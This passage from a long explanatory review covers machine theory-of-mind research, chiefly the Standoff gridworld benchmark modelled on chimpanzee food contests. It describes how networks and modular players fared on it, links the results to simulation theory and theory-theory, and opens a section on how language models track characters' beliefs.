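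More recent projects put ToMnet-style networks inside agents that work with partners. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet to teams and adds a description of the observer as an input, because what teammates do depends partly on what the observer does. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar network in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, to predict a partner's next intended action, such as picking up an onion, but not the partner's beliefs. The network still learns from correct labels supplied by the game, of a kind that Rabinowitz and colleagues expected to be unavailable outside simulations.

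*ToM2Vec* (2026) does test beliefs, using agents that produce written reasoning about their partners. The researchers built an Overcooked kitchen with cupboards for a version of the Sally–Anne test, in which one player leaves and can no longer see the scene. Over 50 runs with different random seeds, the agent scored 0.74 before training and 0.88 after. If each run counts as a pass or a fail, that is 37 passes before and 44 after, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-Consistency, a general method that samples several answers and keeps the most common one, also scored 0.88, so an agent can do equally well on this test without special training in modelling its partner.

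## Can trained networks handle a competitor that is mistaken?

A subordinate in the food contest has to act on its predictions, which ToMnet does not. Researchers at Vanderbilt University built Standoff, a gridworld benchmark based on the chimpanzee contests, to test networks in this position. A small network chose correctly in at least 97 per cent of trials of the kinds it had trained on. But when it had trained only with fully informed competitors, it did poorly against ignorant or mistaken ones. These results come from supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

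### Penn and Povinelli's three stages

The design goes back to Penn and Povinelli's 2007 paper, which proposed two tests to replace the existing ones. One was the opaque-visor test. The other was a longer food contest with several buckets, a large and a small portion of food, and three stages:

1. The subject is alone and learns that it can go to either portion and take it.
2. A dominant joins in. It knows where everything is and always goes for the large portion, so the subject does best to take the small one. Only subjects that learn to give way continue.
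3. The subject faces at least eight different situations in random order. In some of them the dominant has missed something, such as the arrival of the large portion or a later move.

The last stage should expose rules that are good enough for the first two. In stage 2, a subject may learn the rule "if a dominant is present, take the small portion", which never fails there. In stage 3, a subject following this rule misses out on the large portion whenever the dominant doesn't know where it is. The rule "take the large portion if something blocked the dominant's view" fails when the dominant missed only the small portion. Some situations also have a control in which the food moves in the same way but the dominant watches, so the subject can't work out the answer from the moves alone.

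This works only if the stage 3 situations are new to the subject, because with enough practice it could learn the answer to each one separately.

### Choosing an animal test for machines

In *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (2021), Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues reviewed 21 tasks from research on animals and children to find tests suited to artificial agents. The tasks concern preferences, perception, intentions, knowledge, beliefs and deception. They left out emotions and non-literal language, which are hard to express on a grid.

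The researchers wanted each simulated task to keep the original's controls, because such tests often have a simpler solution that the controls are meant to rule out. They wanted seeing and moving to be as easy as possible, so that an untrained network wouldn't fail for reasons unrelated to other minds. They also wanted people to be able to do the same tasks, for comparison. They did not expect the tasks to produce a verdict as simple as "has theory of mind".

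Michelson and colleagues used the food contest as their worked example. A network needs more preparation for it than a chimpanzee does, because a chimpanzee already knows that doors open and shut and that its rivals want food. So they proposed practice tasks to teach the network such things first. They also changed one detail of the 2001 experiments so that once the food is hidden, the subordinate can't see it either and has to remember where it went.

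### How Standoff works

The simulation first appears in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022), which reports no results. In *Standoff* (2024), Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues generated a large set of trials and tested networks on them. Both papers call the dominant the "opponent", and the 2024 paper calls the subordinate the "player".

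The player and the opponent face each other across an 8 × 8 grid with five boxes between them. A large treat and a small treat appear one after the other, each visible for a moment before a box hides it. The treats may then change boxes, again visibly. At times an opaque wall blocks the opponent's view of the boxes. The player can see the wall and everything that happens to the treats. The simulation then releases both agents. Curtains hide them from each other so that the player can't watch where the opponent goes before choosing a box. The boxes are nearer to the opponent, so the opponent wins if both choose the same one.

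The opponent is scripted to go to the place where it last saw the large treat. If it has never seen the large treat, it goes to where it last saw the small one, and if it has seen neither, it goes to the nearest box. Unlike the dominant in Labash and colleagues' contest, this opponent acts on a stored record of where the treats are, which may be wrong. In that limited sense, it has beliefs that the player can infer correctly or incorrectly.

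For agents that learn by reinforcement, Michelson and colleagues recommend making the large treat worth more than n times as much as the small one, where n is the number of boxes. Suppose there are five boxes and the treats are worth 3 points and 1 point. A player that has lost track of the large treat and opens a box at random will find it one time in five, for an average of 0.6 points. It would earn more by always taking the small treat, without ever considering the opponent. If the large treat is worth 6 points, guessing averages 1.2 points, which is more than the small treat is worth. A small penalty for opening an empty box then discourages guessing.

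Each trial in the 2024 set has two placements and up to two moves, which the paper calls swaps. Most swaps take one treat to an empty box, but there are three special cases:

- The two treats exchange places.
- The second treat arrives only after the first has moved, and goes into the box that the first one left.
- The second swap puts a treat in the box that the first swap emptied.

The opponent may see or miss each placement and each swap. Without swaps, there are 2 × 4 = 8 possible orderings of events, because either treat can come first and the opponent can see both placements, only the first, only the second, or neither. One swap gives 8 × 2 × 4 = 64 orderings, since the opponent sees or misses it and the treats can move in four ways. Two swaps give 8 × 4 × 7 = 224, for a total of 296. Stretching the events to fill exactly five time steps turns these into 880 sequences, and varying the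 boxes and whether the opponent is present produces 47,040 different trials.

### Eighteen regimes

Michelson and colleagues sort the trials by what the opponent believes. A capital letter describes its belief about the large treat (T for true, F for false, N for none), and a lowercase letter does the same for the small treat. In regime Tf, for example, the opponent knows where the large treat is but is wrong about the small one. Each of the nine combinations has a version with the opponent present (Tf-p) and one with it absent (Tf-a), which makes 18 regimes. When there is no opponent, the label describes what one would have believed, and the player should take the large treat.

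With the opponent present, the player's best choice follows from the opponent's script:

| Opponent's belief about the large treat | Small treat: true (t) | Small treat: false (f) | Small treat: none (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (T) | Small | Small | Small |
| False (F) | Large | Large | Large |
| None (N) | Large | Large, unless the opponent goes to its box by mistake | Large, unless it is in the nearest box |

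An opponent with a false belief about the large treat goes to a box that doesn't contain it, so the large treat is always free to take. Michelson and colleagues write that most regimes have no single best treat, but under the script as they describe it, only Nf and Nn lack one.

The table also shows that the player seldom needs to know what a mistaken opponent believes. Throughout the F row, the player only needs to know that the opponent is wrong about the large treat, not where the opponent thinks it is. Nf is the only case where the player has to work out which wrong box the opponent will choose.

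### Two treats that trade places unseen

The example that opens the 2024 paper belongs to Nf. Call two of the boxes A and B:

1. The wall blocks the opponent's view while the large treat goes into A.
2. The wall disappears, and the opponent sees the small treat go into B.
3. The wall returns, and the treats trade places. The large treat is now in B and the small one in A.
4. The simulation releases both agents.

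The opponent does not know that a large treat exists. It expects to find the small one in B, so it goes there and gets the large treat by accident. The player should therefore take the small treat from A.

A player that follows the rule "take whatever the opponent did not see" goes to B for the large treat, because the opponent never saw it, and loses to the opponent. The factive strategy that Quillien and Taylor-Davies describe, which tags each fact by whether the other individual knows it, does no better. The player would record that the opponent doesn't know where either treat is, so the large one would look safe. The player has to represent the opponent's particular mistake to choose correctly.

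A complete solution is still short. Let ℓ be the box with the large treat and s the box with the small one. Let b_L and b_S be the boxes where the opponent last saw each of them. The opponent's choice o is

- b_L, if the opponent has seen the large treat
- b_S, if it has seen only the small treat
- the nearest box, if it has seen neither

and the player should choose ℓ if o ≠ ℓ, and s if o = ℓ. In the example, b_L doesn't exist and b_S is B, so o = B. Since ℓ is also B, the player takes s, which is A.

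The next table shows, for each of four rules, the percentage of trials that a player who always remembers where the treats are would get right with an opponent present. These figures rely on a count in the 2024 paper, in which the opponent picks the best box by accident in 34.5 per cent of Nf trials and in no more than 20 per cent of trials in any other regime.

| Player's rule | Tt, Tf, Tn | Ft, Ff, Fn, Nt | Nf | Nn |
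|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the large treat | 0% | 100% | 65.5% | At least 80% |
| Take the small treat if an opponent is present | 100% | 0% | 34.5% | At most 20% |
| Take the large treat unless the opponent knows where it is | 100% | 100% | 65.5% | At least 80% |
| Work out o from where the opponent last saw each treat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third rule uses a single knows-or-doesn't-know tag and takes no account of false beliefs, yet it fails only in some Nf and Nn trials. If Nf-p has the same 1,740 trials as Nf-a, and Nn-p is of average size, this rule would be right in about 95 per cent of all trials with an opponent. A high overall score on Standoff is therefore weak evidence that a player tracks false beliefs, and a high score on Nf is much stronger evidence.

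Penn and Povinelli's logical argument applies even to the fourth rule, because b_L and b_S depend only on events that the player can observe. But a player that keeps b_L up to date has a record of where the opponent would look for the large treat, separate from its own record of where the treat is. A sceptic could refuse to call this a belief attribution, though it serves most of the same functions.

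In 2022, Michelson and colleagues raised a related worry that a player might pass every test by labelling events as seen or unseen "by the opponent", without distinguishing between opponents. They proposed adding several opponents, each with its own wall, and releasing only one. The player would then have to remember which opponent had seen what, as the chimpanzees did when the 2001 experimenters switched the dominant chimpanzee. The 2024 trials have at most one opponent.

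### What the network learned

Michelson and colleagues tested a convolutional LSTM, which uses the same kinds of filters and memory as Labash and colleagues' agent. It has no special part for modelling others. Its input is five frames, each a 7 × 7 view from above with separate layers for walls, treats and the opponent. Its output is one of the five boxes, so guessing would score 20 per cent. The player stays still throughout. The recording ends at release, so the input never shows where the opponent goes, and the network can learn about the opponent's choices only from the correct answers.

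The researchers built 31 training sets and trained three networks on each, from different random starts. Every network received 5,000 batches of 256 trials, or 1.28 million examples. When the training set contained all 47,040 trials, each trial appeared about 27 times.

One training set contained all the trials without an opponent, another contained all the trials with one, and a third contained both. The networks got at least 97 per cent right on the regimes in their own training set, and the three networks trained on each set differed little. Michelson and colleagues treat this result only as a check that the network can do the task, since it may have memorised a rule for each situation. Networks that had never trained with an opponent did well on trials with one only when ignoring the opponent gives the right answer.

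Networks trained with an opponent did worst on tasks in which the two treats swap places twice and end up where they started. An opponent that misses both swaps has a true belief again, and chimpanzees and macaques also fail in this situation. But nine of the ten worst tasks for networks trained without an opponent also included a swap, so some of the difficulty must lie in keeping track of the treats.

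Each of the next 18 training sets contained a single regime. The networks again learned their own regime well, including those trained on Nf-p, where always naming the same treat scores at most 65.5 per cent. So the network can learn to use the place where the opponent last saw the small treat, at least when it is trained on exactly that kind of trial.

Most networks trained on one regime without an opponent did badly on other regimes without an opponent, even though the correct choice is always the large treat. This can't be a failure to understand an opponent's beliefs, because there is no opponent. The networks had apparently learned to follow the treats only through the kinds of sequence they had practised. A poor score with an opponent present may have the same cause.

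Networks trained on Nf-a were an exception and transferred well to several regimes, most notably Ft and Fn, both with and without an opponent. The large treat is the right choice in all four of these cases, so a network that reliably follows it and ignores the opponent will succeed. Nf-a also gives good practice at following treats, because its trials have more swaps than average. Michelson and colleagues found it unclear why networks trained on Nf-p, which has the same swaps, transferred so differently. One likely reason is that the large treat is always the correct answer in Nf-a, while in Nf-p the small treat is correct about a third of the time.

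The last ten training sets come closest to Penn and Povinelli's test. Nine of them add a single regime with an opponent to all the trials without one. The contrast-Tt set adds only fully informed opponents, so it corresponds to stages 1 and 2, and the other regimes serve as stage 3.

Networks trained on contrast-Tt did not generalise well to uninformed or misinformed opponents. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on regimes where the best treat was usually the same as in training, and low on the others. The second rule in the table above, which takes the small treat whenever an opponent is present, would produce this pattern. It makes no errors on contrast-Tt and doesn't depend on what the opponent saw.

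This experiment is better evidence of how the networks handle opponents than the single-regime experiment. Every network had practised following the treats through every kind of sequence, so its errors are less likely to come from unfamiliar swaps.

The tenth set contained the three regimes in which the opponent is informed (Tt), mistaken (Ff) or ignorant (Nn) about both treats, with and without an opponent. Networks trained on this set still struggled with Nf, as did every other network that had not trained on that regime. Michelson and colleagues suggest this is because the opponent finds the large treat by accident in a large share of Nf trials.

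The training answers suggest a further reason. An opponent that doesn't know about the large treat settles for the small one, but this changes the correct answer only in Nf. In Nt the opponent also goes for the small treat, and the player should take the large one, as it would if it were alone. A network that has never trained on Nf therefore has no evidence that opponents ever go for the small treat. It would have to infer this by assuming that the opponent, like itself, takes the best treat it knows about.

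### The comparison with chimpanzees

The 2001 experiments also included uninformed and misinformed competitors, and Michelson and colleagues looked for a parallel in networks. They interpret those experiments as showing that chimpanzees can tell the competitor's states apart when only one piece of food is involved, but not when the competitor knows about one piece and not another. They reasoned that if networks had the same trouble, training on regimes with mixed states (such as Tn) should prepare a network for regimes with matching states (such as Nn) better than the reverse.

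The results showed no such pattern. Transfer from matching to mixed regimes was 10.2 percentage points better on average with an opponent present, with a standard deviation of 21.3 points across pairs of regimes. There are only 18 pairs, and many share the same trained networks, so this is not strong evidence for a difference in either direction.

The chimpanzee results are also uncertain. Hare and colleagues did not consider their two-piece experiment a valid test, partly because the dominants tended to follow the subordinate. They also suspected that using two pieces of food had made the contest less competitive, since subordinates obtained 54 per cent of the food even in the extra trials meant to discourage them.

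Kaminski and colleagues' cup game is a better comparison. Its warm-up trials resembled stage 2, since both animals saw everything and took turns choosing. The chimpanzees then coped with a competitor that had not seen one of the two pieces, but not with one that had a false belief.

Chimpanzees that could deal with informed competitors could also deal with partly ignorant ones without special training on ignorance, but the networks trained on contrast-Tt could not. Networks trained on every regime could also handle false beliefs, but only in situations included in their training. The chimpanzees already had years of experience with others that had missed things, whereas the networks had no experience with other agents before training.

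### How much the failure shows

Michelson and colleagues conclude that their network mostly picks up "shallow mechanical patterns" and does not learn to draw correct inferences or act on them. Its behaviour fits this description, but the training sets made such patterns very likely. Of the nine sets that add a single regime with an opponent, four require only that the network always take the large treat, three require it to take the small treat when an opponent is present, and contrast-Nn requires a rule about the nearest box. Only contrast-Nf makes it useful to track what the opponent saw.

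In the contrast-Tt training set, "the opponent goes where the large treat is" and "the opponent goes where it last saw the large treat" predict the same thing in every trial. No amount of training on that set can favour one over the other, so the choice between them depends on the learner's prior knowledge and biases. Penn and Povinelli intended this because they wanted to find out what an animal already understands. When a network that starts from random weights fails, it shows only that this design doesn't favour the right generalisation by default. The network might still learn it from more varied opponents.

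The conclusion is also based on one small architecture and a fixed amount of training. A larger network, or one of a different type, might generalise differently from the same trials. The network does receive enough information to solve the tasks, since a hand-written program gets every trial right in Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda (2025), *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*.

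The study also trained only three networks per training set. They usually agreed closely, with an average standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points. But the three trained on Tt-p alone had a standard deviation of 24 points when tested on Tf-p, although the small treat is always the right choice in both regimes. With this much variation between random starts, many more runs are needed. The researchers did not check whether the networks internally represent the opponent's beliefs, but they mention this as a next step. A network could represent those beliefs and still make little use of them when choosing a box.

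### Reinforcement learning on Standoff

Standoff can also be used to train agents by reinforcement learning, and the researchers designed it to work with standard software for doing so. The 2024 paper does not report any agents trained this way. The only published result is one sentence in Michelson's two-page research summary, *Theory of Mind* (2023). It reports that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms had succeeded at a preliminary navigation task, but none performed consistently on the tasks that measure theory of mind.

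Those agents had a harder problem than the supervised network, because they learned only what was in the box they reached and also had to find their way across the grid. An agent could earn a treat in many trials while ignoring the opponent, and it would then have to abandon a strategy that often worked to find a better one. Michelson gives no scores and doesn't break down the errors, so the agents may have failed to predict the opponent or just lost track of the treats.

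## Which step of the reasoning fails in new situations?

In a 2025 workshop paper, Michelson and colleagues built a Standoff player from modules to find out whether a player's errors come from losing track of the treats or from misjudging what the opponent saw. Each module handles one step of the reasoning, and the researchers could replace any of them with a small neural network. The module that works out when the opponent can see performed worst in new situations. But it was also the hardest to train on familiar situations, so its failure is difficult to interpret.

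### A player made of modules

Five kinds of module turn the five recorded frames of a trial into a choice of box:

| Module | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | Where is each treat in each frame? | Probabilities for the five boxes and for "no treat" |
| Vision | Could this agent see the boxes in each frame? | Five numbers, close to 0 or 1 |
| Presence | Is there an opponent? | One number, close to 0 or 1 |
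| Belief | Where does this agent think each treat ended up? | Probabilities for the five boxes and for "never seen" |
| Decision | Which box will this agent choose? | Five numbers, one for each box |

One chain of modules works out what the player sees and believes. A parallel chain works out what the opponent sees, what it therefore believes and which box it will choose. The player's decision module uses this prediction to pick a treat. It picks the large one unless the opponent is heading for it, in which case it picks the small one.

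Suppose a wall blocks the opponent's view while the small treat goes into box 2. The opponent then watches the large treat go into box 4 but doesn't see it being moved to box 1. The player's own belief module puts the large treat in box 1. The opponent's chain puts it in box 4 and predicts that the opponent will go there, so the player can safely take the large treat from box 1.

The hand-written belief rule adds up an agent's sightings of a treat and counts later ones more heavily. In simplified form, the score for box x is

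Σ v_t e^(2t) p_t(x)

where p_t(x) is the probability that the treat is in box x in frame t, and v_t is 1 if the agent could see that frame and 0 if it couldn't. Each frame counts about 7.4 times as much as the one before, so a new sighting outweighs all the earlier ones together. In the example, v_t is 0 for the opponent when the large treat moves, which leaves only the sighting in box 4.

Each module can be a hand-written rule like this one, a source of random noise, or a trained network. The networks are very small. The belief network has 35 inputs, 16 intermediate units, and 6 outputs, which makes 678 adjustable numbers if each unit has the usual constant term.

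A trained module learns only from whether the player chose the right box. Nobody tells the vision module whether the opponent could really see. The hand-written rules are differentiable, meaning that a small change in their input has a calculable effect on their output, so the training procedure can trace an error in the final choice back through them. Let v be the output of the opponent's vision module, b the opponent's predicted belief, o its predicted choice, c the player's choice and L the error. Then

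∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂c × ∂c/∂o × ∂o/∂b × ∂b/∂v

Each factor measures how strongly one step affects the next. If any factor is zero, the vision module learns nothing from that trial. For example, when there is no opponent, the predicted choice doesn't affect the player's choice, so ∂c/∂o is zero.

### Replacing modules with noise

Michelson and colleagues sorted the Standoff trials into four test sets:

| Test set | Opponent |
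|---|---|
| Solo | None |
| Informed | Knows where both treats are |
| ToM-Simple | Has never seen the large treat, and perhaps neither treat, and sees no treat move |
| ToM-Complex | Has any other combination of beliefs, including all false ones |

When every module was hand-written, the player scored 100 per cent on all four sets. The researchers then replaced the output of one module at a time with random output. Noise in the player's own decision module reduced its score to 20 per cent, which is chance with five boxes, and noise in its treat or belief module lowered it nearly as much. Noise in the opponent's vision, belief or decision module made no difference on Solo but lowered the scores on the other sets. With noise in the presence module, the player overlooked an informed opponent half the time, went for the large treat and lost it.

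On ToM-Simple, noise in the opponent's vision module often made the player mistake an ignorant opponent for an informed one and settle for the small treat. On ToM-Complex, noise in this module did more harm than noise in any other module that models the opponent.

The design almost guarantees that every module will be necessary, because each module's information can reach the final choice only through that module. A network trained in one piece might solve the same trials without any step that works out what the opponent sees. The noise experiment still shows which steps matter in which trials, which helps interpret the results when a network has to learn one of those steps.

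### Learning one module at a time

In the second experiment, Michelson and colleagues trained a network for one module and left the others hand-written. In two further versions, they trained a whole chain at once. The first training set contained only Solo trials, the second added Informed, the third added ToM-Simple, and the fourth included all trials. The first two match the stages that Penn and Povinelli proposed for animals. Michelson and colleagues added ToM-Simple because a player that has met only informed opponents has no evidence of what an uninformed one will do.

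They trained 20 networks for each version, giving each network about 4.1 million examples. They kept the three with the lowest error on a held-back tenth of the training trials and tested those on all four sets.

- The player's own treat and vision modules generalised well to every test set, even after narrow training.
- The presence module generalised once training included Informed trials.
- The opponent's treat and belief modules generalised to ToM-Complex once training included ToM-Simple.
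- The player's own belief module reached only 88 per cent, although Solo already contains the same patterns of treat movement as the harder sets.
- With a trained vision module for the opponent, the player scored between 40 and 52 per cent on ToM-Complex after training on the simpler sets.

Michelson and colleagues see a clear asymmetry in which modules about oneself generalise and modules about the other agent don't. The difference between the two vision modules looks like the best example, but their tasks are different. Nothing ever blocks the player's view in these trials, so its own vision module can output "can see" every time and always be correct, whereas the opponent's vision module has to detect a wall. For belief, the pattern is reversed, because the opponent's module generalised after ToM-Simple training while the player's own fell short.

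The researchers think the player's belief module performed poorly because learned and hand-written parts are hard to combine. They also suspect that their feedforward networks, which take in all five frames at once, are poorly suited to sequences. Such a network has separate weights for each frame, so what it learns about a treat that moves in frame 3 doesn't automatically apply to one that moves in frame 4. A recurrent network would not have this problem because it applies the same weights at every step.

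### Why the opponent's vision was hard to learn

The scores of 40 to 52 per cent measure how often the player chose the right box, not how often the module was right about what the opponent could see. If the module ignored the wall and always output "can see", the player would take the small treat whenever an opponent was present. That choice is correct in the ToM-Complex trials where the opponent knows where the large treat is but has missed something about the small one, so the player could get part of its score while ignoring the wall. Training on Solo and Informed would not correct this, since "can see" never leads to an error there.

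The module also had trouble with kinds of trial it had trained on. When training included every kind of trial, the versions with other trained modules scored above 98 per cent on held-back trials. But no network for the module the paper here calls "perception-op", almost certainly the opponent's vision module, fully learned all four sets. Its poor results on ToM-Complex therefore can't be only a failure to generalise.

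Judging whether something blocks the opponent's view is easy. The hand-written version reads fixed positions in the recording, and a linear network can do the same. Learning this from the final choice alone is probably the hard part, because many errors about what the opponent saw don't change which box is right. For instance, if the opponent has already seen the large treat and it stays put, it doesn't matter whether the opponent sees the small one arrive.

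The hand-written rules may also weaken the learning signal. To make yes-or-no judgements differentiable, they use an S-shaped curve,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

where x is the distance from the threshold and k sets the steepness. The slope of the curve scales any learning signal that passes back through it. With k = 90, the value in the study, the slope at x = 0.5 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, while with k = 5 it would be about 0.35. Michelson and colleagues found that gentler curves did help the perceptual modules to learn, but they also limited how accurate the player could become.

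If the researchers had labeled each frame with whether the opponent could see, the module would very likely have learned from a modest number of examples how the wall affects the opponent's view. The hand-written modules could then have handled the remaining steps. The experiment therefore tests whether training with only the right box as the label is enough to teach a network what another agent sees, and with this design it was not. This finding is narrower than Michelson and colleagues' conclusion that taking another's visual perspective is a core challenge for theory of mind.

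The results for each version were very consistent, but they come from the best three of 20 networks, so they don't show how an ordinary run turned out. Because the researchers chose these three without looking at the test scores for new situations, the choice doesn't directly inflate those scores.

### Simulation theory and theory-theory

The parallel chains come from simulation theory, which holds that people predict others by using their own minds as a model. Its modern form dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997). To predict a chess opponent's next move, for example, a person imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses their own decision-making to choose a move on that basis, and attributes that choice to the opponent.

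Its main rival, theory-theory, holds that people apply a body of mostly unspoken principles about minds. One is a "law of sight", roughly that someone who looks towards an object in good conditions will see it. Another is that someone who wants an outcome, and believes an action will bring it about, will decide to take that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes a disagreement among supporters about where the principles come from. Some hold that a specialised mental module contains them, which may be inborn or develop through experience. Others hold that children work them out from evidence, much as scientists would, and typically add the idea of a false belief at around the age of four.

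The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare predicting a person's decisions to predicting how an aeroplane will behave. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or build a model of the plane and test it. Similarly, people can apply a theory of how decisions work or simulate the decision with their own decision-making mechanism. Simulation needs less stored knowledge because it doesn't require the theory, but people have to keep their own knowledge out of the simulation. Simulation theory therefore predicts egocentric errors, in which people attribute to others what they themselves would think in the same situation.

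### Using the same weights for self and other

A neural network can reuse a mechanism by sharing its weights, so that the same module processes both the player's situation and the opponent's. Michelson and colleagues hoped that sharing would let the player apply what it had learned about itself to the opponent. They compared three arrangements. Let θ₁ be the weights of the player's module and θ₂ the weights of the opponent's.

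- In a split player, θ₁ and θ₂ are separate, and each learns from its own errors.
- In a shared player, both are the same set of weights θ, which learns from both uses: ∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂θ₁ + ∂L/∂θ₂.
- In a detached player, the weights are also the same, but training uses only ∂L/∂θ₁. The module learns from the player's own experience and is then applied unchanged to the opponent.

The treat and belief modules generalised no better with shared or detached training than with split training. Shared training marginally improved results for the decision module and for players in which all the modules were trained. No arrangement did consistently well on ToM-Complex.

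The small gain for the decision module makes some sense. The player has learned to take the small treat when it can't have the large one, and a shared decision module could carry this habit over to an opponent that doesn't know about the large treat. The gain is too small to show that this happened.

### What it is like to miss an event

The opponent often misses something, but the player always sees everything, so the player's own experience contains no example of an outdated belief or an unseen treat.

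The effect is easiest to follow in a detached belief module. Five of its 35 inputs indicate whether the agent could see each frame, and for the player they are always 1. Training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so for any one unit it changes all five weights by the same amount. The module never learns to ignore what happened in a frame whose visibility input is 0. When it processes the opponent's situation, the treat's latest position is still among its other inputs, and it tends to place the opponent's belief there too. This is the egocentric error that simulation theory predicts, in which the player's knowledge is attributed to the opponent.

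Infants seem to benefit from experience of this kind. Meltzoff and Brooks also tested 12-month-olds, who often follow a blindfolded adult's head turns as if the adult could see. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* reports that most of those who had worn an opaque blindfold themselves did not follow the turns. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes how Atsushi Senju and colleagues extended the idea to false beliefs. Their 18-month-olds wore either an opaque blindfold or a trick one they could see through, then watched a puppet remove a hidden object while an actor wore the same blindfold. Only infants who had worn the opaque one expected the actor to behave as if the object were still there.

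During training, Michelson and colleagues showed their player five versions of each trial, each with some frames hidden at random. The chance of any given frame being hidden rose from zero at the start to 50 per cent halfway through training. The player formed a belief about the treats from each version, and an extra module, the combiner, merged the five beliefs into one, giving more weight to the more certain ones. During testing, the player saw every frame.

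Masking clearly improved shared treat modules but did not help the others consistently. Some masked players did not even fully learn their training trials.

The combiner may be part of the reason. At the highest rate of masking, the chance that at least one of the five versions shows a given frame is

1 − (½)⁵ ≈ 97%

so the player as a whole hardly ever misses anything. If one version loses track of the treat, another usually makes up for it, and the mistake may not affect the player's choice. Training then has little reason to correct what that version believed. The infants in a blindfold could not see at all and had no other view to fall back on.

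The scripted opponent assumes that nothing moved while it couldn't see, but a player that knows treats often move should be less sure after a gap in its own view. The hand-written belief rule allows for this with a setting for how likely treats are to move unseen, which the researchers set to 0.3 for the player and 0 for the opponent. The designers' own solution therefore uses slightly different belief rules for self and other, which a module with identical weights for both can't follow exactly.

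Having the experience may also not be enough if applying it takes several steps. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* found that adults' own experience with a blindfold did not automatically make another person's belief affect their responses. The paper suggests that the task may have demanded too much, because participants had to recognise the blindfold, remember what wearing it was like, apply this to the other person, work out what that person could see and infer a belief from it.

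### What this means for simulation theory

The failure of weight sharing counts against the idea that reusing a mechanism is enough for understanding others, though few simulation theorists would defend that idea without qualification. The philosopher Susan Hurley defined mental simulation as reuse, but Alvin Goldman objected that a simulated state must also resemble the state it stands for. In Goldman's example, one person pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while another looks at a banana. The first person is reusing their visual system but is not simulating the other's experience. A definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires both reuse and resemblance. A shared module that assigns the player's own belief to a mistaken opponent meets only the reuse requirement, because the assigned belief doesn't resemble the opponent's actual belief.

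According to simulation theory, people also adjust for differences between their own situation and the other person's. In Standoff, the most important adjustment is leaving out what the opponent didn't see, which depends on the vision module. Sharing weights can't provide this adjustment if the player's own view never changes.

Heal's version of the theory gives a further reason to expect trouble at this step. Heal limits simulation to rational connections between thoughts, such as deciding to phone a restaurant because one wants sushi and believes that the restaurant sells it. Predicting the mental effects of a drug requires knowing what the drug does. The effect of a wall on what someone sees seems more like the effect of a drug. If so, a player should simulate the opponent's decision but use a principle like the law of sight to work out what the opponent saw. Many researchers now favour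 this sort of combination of the two theories.

The player already combines simulation and theory to some extent. Daniel Dennett has argued that simulation is theory in disguise. Someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind must rely on what they know about bridges, and Dennett thinks the same is true of imagining another person's beliefs. Heal and Goldman reply that people are similar enough to model one another without such knowledge. But the researchers gave this player the principle that seeing leads to believing and believing to choosing, so it only had to fill in the steps.

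Michelson and colleagues describe their arrangement as one of many that could solve the task. Cuzzolin proposes a wider search, in which simulations of different people or groups share the same building blocks to reduce the number of designs to try. The candidates include Bayesian hierarchies of mental states and models based on beliefs, desires and intentions.

Changing the learning signal might matter more than changing the arrangement. Michelson and colleagues suggest a version of theory-theory in which modules learn to predict the opponent's observed behaviour, as ToMnet did with the agents it was trained to predict. They also imagine an opponent that could report what it had believed, but warn that a module might still not generalise.

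Another approach is to put the player in the opponent's place. A wall would sometimes block its view, and it would have to choose a box based on what it had seen. Missing an event would then count fully against it, with no other version of the trial to make up for it. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025), a conference abstract on the same project, lists this role reversal among the methods compared but gives no scores. The group does not seem to have published a follow-up.

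## Do these findings carry over to language models and other agents trained today?

Large language models can track what the characters in a short story have seen, and changing the internal activity involved in this tracking changes their answers. They are less reliable when the wording changes or when they have to act on what another agent knows. No published study seems to have tested a language model as the subordinate in the chimpanzee food contest, so the evidence comes from stories, guessing games and simulated households.

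The test most similar in purpose comes from *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Models had to predict what a story character would do next, given only what that character knew, and to notice when a character acted on knowledge they couldn't have. Most of the leading models scored close to chance on both tasks, far below people. The first task makes it easy to commit the egocentric error that simulation theory predicts. In shorter and more regular stories, some models avoid this error often enough for researchers to study how they do it.

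### Tracing what one character saw

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, which every layer updates, and a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to that list. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines this processing in three models. Its main results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

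Each story has two characters and two opaque containers. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. Some versions specify whether Bob can observe Carla's actions. If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "coffee" when he could observe Carla and "unknown" when he couldn't.

The researchers used interchange interventions. They ran the model on two related stories, copied its activity at a chosen token and layer from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. They had written down in advance how the answer should change if their account of the mechanism was right.

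In one experiment, the right answer to the first story was coffee, the second drink mentioned, and the right answer to the other story was tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the last token's activity from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the coffee story but the wrong answer to both questions. At those layers, the token apparently carries something like "the drink mentioned first", which the model uses to retrieve the drink itself a few layers later.

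Prakash and colleagues call this mechanism a lookback. The model stores a label beside a piece of information and carries a copy of the label forward. When the information is needed, attention matches the two copies of the label and retrieves the information. This suits a model that processes a story before it receives the question.

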